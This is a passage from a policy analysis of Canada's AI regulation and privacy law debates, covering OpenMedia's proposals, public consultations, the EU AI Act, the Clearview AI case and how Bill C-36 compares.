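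The signatories' alternative was the People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* explains that it accepted anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, and offered guides for writing group submissions. The consultation closed on 15 March 2026, and Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the submissions went to the prime minister and two ministers on 30 March, about two months before the strategy came out. The sprint had far more participants, at 11,300, though one submission to the People's Consultation could represent a whole meeting. Because the organizers opposed the sprint, their process was no more likely than the government's to attract a representative group.

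### Hatfield's complaint to the Senate

On 15 April 2026 Hatfield (2026) told the Senate Committee on Transport and Communications that AI could flood the channels citizens use to reach their government. He gave the example of the sprint, for which Solomon's office reported 11,300 responses but "requested no identifying details", so nobody knew how many came from real Canadians, legitimate organizations or AI agents. The office then used AI to condense the responses, and Hatfield asked whether any human in government had read a single word of them.

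The government's account supports much of this. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) gives an age group for 3,146 participants and a location for 3,132, fewer than 30% of participants in each case. About 2% of those locations were outside Canada. The survey therefore collected some personal details, contrary to what Hatfield's wording suggests, but those details do not show that a respondent was a real person.

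Hatfield was also right about the use of AI. ISED used four language models to sort the responses into themes, and took some of the report's text directly from their output. But ISED also describes human review at several stages, and says the system categorized at least 90% of responses correctly. Staff could hardly have checked that without reading some of them, so the answer to his question is probably yes. A 10% error rate would put about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses in the wrong category.

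Outsiders could check the government's summary because ISED published the responses and the expert reports. The technology news site BetaKit published an independent analysis of the public responses, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, because the official report gave no figures for how many people held each view. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the expert reports with the government's account of them. He found that the government presented trust and safety as a point of consensus, although some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. Geist used two AI tools for his own summary, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the government's.

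As a remedy, Hatfield proposed that the government build a civic engagement tool. It would verify that participants are real Canadian residents without harvesting their data, make consultations easier to follow, and give the government a tamper-proof record of what people said. One way to verify residency would be for a trusted body to check it once and issue a credential that reveals nothing else to the consultation website. Hatfield did not say who would check residency or what would happen to residents without the right documents.

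Hatfield named Estonia as the leader in this area. Estonians have a state-issued digital identity, but their digital signatures include the signer's name and personal code, so Canada would have to add the privacy protection itself. The tool could keep out foreign participants and automated accounts, but it could not stop a verified resident from submitting AI-written text. It also would not address leading questions or short deadlines, OpenMedia's main complaints in 2025.

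### The transparency consultation of 2026

The Government of Canada (2026) opened another consultation on 23 July, this time on AI transparency. It ran for two months, twice as long as the sprint, and came with a discussion paper that left open whether any new rules were needed. OpenMedia took part, and in October it welcomed the "participatory process" as a way to understand the problem with a wider range of people before regulating further.

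*Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), still had the features that Hatfield had criticized in April. It offered an anonymous survey, with email as the alternative, and warned that AI tools might process the feedback. The consultation was again run by ISED, the ministry whose conflict of interest had worried Hatfield in 2023.

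The government was finally consulting on transparency rules before drafting a bill. The consultation opened too late to shape the regulator, because Bills C-34 and C-36 were already before Parliament.

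## Privacy rights and limits on harmful uses of AI

OpenMedia's first proposals for the content of the law dealt with personal data, and it set out its own AI rules in 2025 and 2026. Starting with privacy makes sense for surveillance, because a system that tracks or profiles people needs data on their faces, locations, messages or purchases. Privacy law offers less protection against AI that harms people without using their data, such as a chatbot that gives an anonymous user dangerous medical advice.

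### The privacy rules OpenMedia wanted first

In its 2023 brief, OpenMedia said the most important change Parliament could make was to recognize privacy as a fundamental human right. It wanted that wording in the CPPA itself, because it thought a preamble shared by three Acts would do little to guide later interpretation. It also wanted the right to rank above companies' economic interests. The CPPA's purpose clause already recognized a "right of privacy", but listed it alongside organizations' need to use personal information.

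Suppose a shopping mall wants to run face recognition on every visitor to deter theft. The CPPA's 2022 text required a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, given the sensitivity of the data, the business need, any less intrusive methods and the loss of privacy. OpenMedia's wording would have given the visitors' interests more weight in that test, but it would not have banned the cameras.

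Hatfield asked the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology for "ongoing, informed and withdrawable consent for all use of our data". Requiring consent limits AI because companies often want to reuse data they collected for another purpose. People who upload photos to share with relatives, for example, have not agreed to let a company train a face recognition system on them. The CPPA would generally have required new consent for a new purpose, but it had wide exceptions. A company could collect or use data without consent if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the potential harm to the person. It could also use de-identified data for internal research and development, which could include training a model.

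Hatfield wanted the consent exceptions removed. Taken literally, that goes too far, since they also covered medical emergencies, court orders and fraud detection, and a bank cannot usefully ask a suspected fraudster for consent. OpenMedia's brief focused on the business exceptions, which is easier to defend. OpenMedia also wanted to keep PIPEDA's rule that consent is valid only if a company can reasonably expect people to understand the consequences. If someone withdraws consent, a company can stop using their data, but the data will still influence any model already trained on it. Neither Hatfield nor the brief addressed this technical limit.

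The CPPA classed only minors' data as sensitive by definition. OpenMedia wanted a list of sensitive categories, as in the GDPR, and also cited a proposed American law that covered precise location and private communications. Under the CPPA, the sensitivity of data would have affected the form of consent, retention periods and security. Without a list, a company collecting face data would have been the first to judge how sensitive that data was.

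Another gap concerned data brokers, which trade in information about people they may never deal with. OpenMedia proposed defining them in law, requiring them to register with an independent body, publishing a searchable register, and letting people opt out and have their data deleted. Brokers' profiles are useful data for AI that scores or targets individuals. A register would help people find out who holds their data, though they would still have to opt out with each broker separately.

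Hatfield also wanted privacy law to cover every non-governmental body, including political parties, non-profits like his own and vendors that sell data tools to governments. Parties keep files on voters and can use AI to predict how someone will vote and tailor messages to them. OpenMedia complained that federal parties wrote their own privacy policies, audited themselves and faced no penalties. Hatfield told MPs, incorrectly, that no other advanced democracy exempted parties from privacy law. Australia's Privacy Act, which OpenMedia's brief had praised for its categories of sensitive data, exempted registered political parties.

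### The AI rules of 2025 and 2026

Hatfield and Fung signed the letter that OpenMedia sent to Solomon in November 2025. Its main proposals for AI rules were:

- **Risk-based tiers** on the EU model, with stricter rules for uses that carry higher social risks.
- **Ex-ante regulation**, which OpenMedia described as legal measures that forbid "some clearly harmful and manipulative behaviours".
- **Regulatory sandboxes**, or supervised test environments, where civil society groups would help check whether outsiders can audit a company's systems and whether people can obtain redress.
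- **Opt-in consent** before developers use personal or copyrighted data to train AI, with fines for those who ignore a refusal. Platforms that also run search or social media services could not punish users for opting out.

OpenMedia did not list the practices it would ban or the uses it would put in the highest tier, so most of the difficult decisions still have to be made. ICLMG, McSorley's organization, was more specific in its submission to the People's Consultation. Its proposed list of bans includes deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age, disability or poverty. The government could add to the list by regulation.

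The opt-in rule would have the largest effect on AI companies. A developer that copies billions of web pages has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned on them for consent, so a strict rule would prohibit much of how language models are now built. OpenMedia also suggested licensing and a possible levy on models trained on Canadian works. These would be easier to administer, but they would pay creators without giving individuals control over their personal data.

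In its September 2026 submission, OpenMedia warned the government against relying on disclosure alone. It asked for regulations that let people give or refuse consent, contest a decision made by an AI system and appeal to a human. If a bank uses AI to reject a loan application, a right to contest the decision could get the application reviewed again, while a notice that AI was involved would not change the decision. OpenMedia also wanted to limit consumer notices to important decisions, uses of data and points where a human alternative exists, because people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere.

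The right to refuse an automated decision is the hardest of these rights to design. Banks would need to keep a second process running if they had to offer every applicant a human decision, but the right would give applicants little protection if banks could turn away anyone who refused the automated one.

### The survey behind the proposals

OpenMedia based the 2025 letter partly on a survey of its own community that August, which drew 3,020 responses. OpenMedia reported that 64% supported EU-style tiers, 61% supported ex-ante regulation and 95% wanted stricter rules for high-risk industries. Only 10% chose an open market with minimal oversight. Respondents could apparently choose more than one approach, since the shares add up to well over 100%. Elsewhere in the letter, OpenMedia put support for sandboxes at "more than 61%", so either sandboxes and ex-ante regulation were almost equally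 popular or one of the figures is a mistake.

The letter repeatedly describes these results as what "Canadians" want, but the survey cannot establish that, because its respondents followed a digital rights group and chose to fill in a form headed "Take Action", which required a name, an email address and a postal code. Before the questions about types of regulation, the form included a statement that the government had developed AIDA "without meaningful public input". The 95% figure comes from a question about whether "particularly high risk" industries should face stricter rules than others, and few people would answer no to that. OpenMedia also cited a Leger poll in which 85% of Canadians wanted AI tools regulated. That poll is better evidence of general support for regulation, but not of support for any particular design.

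The survey questions also do not closely match OpenMedia's recommendations. The form defined ex-ante regulation as precautionary rules before new models are released, which could mean testing or paperwork, whereas OpenMedia's recommendation was about bans. 77% of respondents opposed training on copyrighted works without permission, but no question covered whether developers should need people's consent to train on their personal data. Between 95% and 97% supported each of AIDA's three criminal offences, although OpenMedia had asked Parliament to remove the whole Act.

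### How the EU rules compare

The EU AI Act is much more specific than OpenMedia's proposals. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover social scoring, crime predictions based only on profiling, most systems that infer emotions at work or school, and systems that cause significant harm by using manipulative techniques or exploiting vulnerable people. Police may use live face recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions.

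A high-risk tier below the bans covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and migration. Before putting these systems on the market, providers must manage risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, are mainly subject to transparency rules.

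The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. It also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so Canada would have no enforcement record to learn from if it copied the tiers now.

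The rights OpenMedia requested in 2026 resemble those in the GDPR more than those in the AI Act. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but that right will have little effect until the high-risk rules start. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions, it usually gives the person the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. On training data, OpenMedia went further than the EU, which generally lets developers mine copyrighted works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.

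### Discrimination, national security and group harms

Hatfield said least about discrimination. He did not mention it in his opening statement, and OpenMedia's brief relied on the report by Tessono and colleagues to cover AIDA's other shortcomings. The 2025 letter proposed no rule against biased decisions. Consent does not prevent such decisions, since a job applicant can agree to automated screening and still receive a biased score.

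Konikoff told the same House of Commons committee that the bill had to recognize equality rights "in the face of data discrimination and algorithmic bias", and that privacy should be a human right in AIDA as well as the CPPA. He also wanted the law to name biometric data as sensitive. He said that police and shopping malls were already using face recognition, often without people's knowledge, and that its abuse can be particularly devastating for marginalized groups.

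McSorley found a national security gap in the privacy half of the bill, as he had in AIDA. Section 47 of the CPPA would have let a company hand over personal information without consent when a government institution asked for it, identified its legal authority and said it suspected a link to national security, defence or international affairs. Section 48 would have let a company hand over the information unasked if it suspected such a link itself, whereas it needed reasonable grounds to report a breach of the law on its own initiative. McSorley wanted both sections deleted. Together, the gaps in AIDA and the CPPA would have let a company build an AI tool for an intelligence agency with no duties under AIDA and supply it with data that nobody had agreed to share. The EU AI Act would not have been a useful model here, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security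 purposes.

Privacy rights are also limited in addressing the harm to groups that concerned Andrey, because they protect individuals. AI-generated lies that change an election can harm voters even if nobody misused their data. The EU Act also applies to public authorities, as Andrey wanted for Canada, whereas Hatfield's broader privacy law would have covered only non-governmental bodies.

### Clearview AI as a test

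Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos of faces from websites and social media, turned them into biometric templates (numerical descriptions of a face), and sold police access to the database. In February 2021 the Privacy Commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that it had broken Canadian privacy law. PIPEDA therefore already prohibited the collection, but Clearview rejected the findings, and the federal Commissioner could not order it to delete anything.

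The CPPA would also have prohibited Clearview's collection of photos. A company could have collected publicly available information without consent only if regulations specified that kind of information. Clearview might have claimed a legitimate interest, but a reasonable person would be unlikely to expect a stranger to put their holiday photos in a police database. The Commissioner would have gained the power to issue orders.

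OpenMedia argued that Clearview could nevertheless have kept the facial data, because section 55(2)(f) let a company refuse a deletion request if it had already scheduled the data for deletion under its retention policy. OpenMedia concluded that a company could collect data illegally, schedule it for deletion and then refuse deletion requests from the people in its database.

The bill's wording does not support this. Section 55(1) gave people three grounds for requesting deletion:

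1. Paragraph (a): the company had collected, used or disclosed the data in breach of the Act.
2. Paragraph (b): the person had withdrawn consent.
3. Paragraph (c): the company no longer needed the data to provide a service the person had requested.

Section 55(2) allowed refusals only "in the circumstances described in paragraph (1)(b) or (c)". Unlawfully collected data came under paragraph (a), so the exception did not apply to it and Clearview could not have used a retention schedule as a defence. The exception did weaken the position of adults who had withdrawn consent, because a company could have kept their data until the scheduled date, although it would have had to stop using it.

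OpenMedia is more persuasive on the practical point that people rarely learn when a company has scraped their photos. If the company denied breaking the law, as Clearview did, anyone who did find out would have had to file a complaint and wait.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have added little protection. It would have made using illegally obtained personal information an offence only if the information had been obtained through an offence. Collecting data without consent would have breached the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, but it was not one of the offences that act listed. Champagne's amendments to AIDA would have classified most biometric identification as high-impact. That would have created duties to assess and reduce risks, but it would not have banned the database.

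OpenMedia's proposed statutory list of sensitive data would have made clear that face templates need express consent, and people could have used its proposed register of data brokers to find where to send deletion requests. But a company willing to ignore consent might not register. The ex-ante bans that OpenMedia requested in 2025 could include face scraping, though OpenMedia did not name the practice.

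The EU AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. A regulator can enforce the ban without proving that anyone was harmed or waiting for someone to discover their own photo in a database. Enforcement against a foreign company is still difficult. When the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million under the GDPR in 2024, the company replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

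### What Bill C-36 grants

Bill C-36 includes several of the privacy rights OpenMedia wanted, but almost none of its proposed AI rules. The table is based on the House of Commons of Canada's first-reading text of the bill and, for automated decisions, a summary by Gowling WLG.

| OpenMedia's request | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|
| Privacy as a human right, above business interests | A "fundamental right" in the purpose clause, beside organizations' need to use data |
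| Informed, withdrawable consent with fewer exceptions | Consent remains the general rule and people can withdraw it, but companies may also disclose data for a legitimate interest |
| Defined sensitive data | Yes, including biometric, genetic, health and children's data; location and financial data are not on the list |
| Coverage of political parties | Not named in the scope clause, which centres on commercial activity |
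| Definition and register of data brokers | No |
| Risk-based tiers and bans on harmful AI | No |
| Opt-in consent for training data | No specific rule; the general consent rules and exceptions apply |
| Right to contest an AI decision before a human | In part, through written representations to an employee who can review it |

OpenMedia wanted the new wording on privacy in the operative text and welcomes its inclusion there. In *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act erodes federal privacy rights*, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which Konikoff represented in 2023, calls the recognition "purely rhetorical" and says other provisions undermine it. The wording could still influence a close case, but it does not put privacy above commercial interests.

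C-36 counts information "inferred about the individual" as personal information, a less prominent change that may matter more for AI. If a retailer's software guesses from someone's purchases that they are pregnant, privacy law would cover that guess as well as the purchase records.

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, finds that Bill C-36 strengthens the language on rights but also expands the exceptions to consent. A company that relies on a legitimate interest would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment. The bill drops the exception for "socially beneficial purposes" that OpenMedia had criticized in the CPPA, but keeps both national security exceptions that McSorley wanted deleted.

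Companies could not use the business exceptions to influence a person's behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG thinks this would in effect require express consent for targeted advertising and personalized pricing. This is the closest the bill comes to limiting manipulation, but a company could still do these things to anyone who clicked "agree". OpenMedia raised the same objection to a similar rule in the CPPA.

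Under the bill, people could require a company to dispose of their data, which the company could do by anonymizing it. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a commentary on a Canadian privacy law blog, doubts the government's suggestion that this right would let people have deepfakes deleted in every case. It also notes that the bill does not expressly allow companies to collect public personal information from the internet to train AI.

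Section 63 would apply to automated decisions that have a "legal or similarly significant effect", a higher threshold than the "significant impact" in the CPPA. A rejected loan applicant could ask which kinds of personal information the bank's system used, where they came from and what the main factors were. The applicant could then argue the case in writing to an employee able to review the decision. This goes further than the CPPA, which offered only the explanation, but it would not let the applicant refuse an automated decision.
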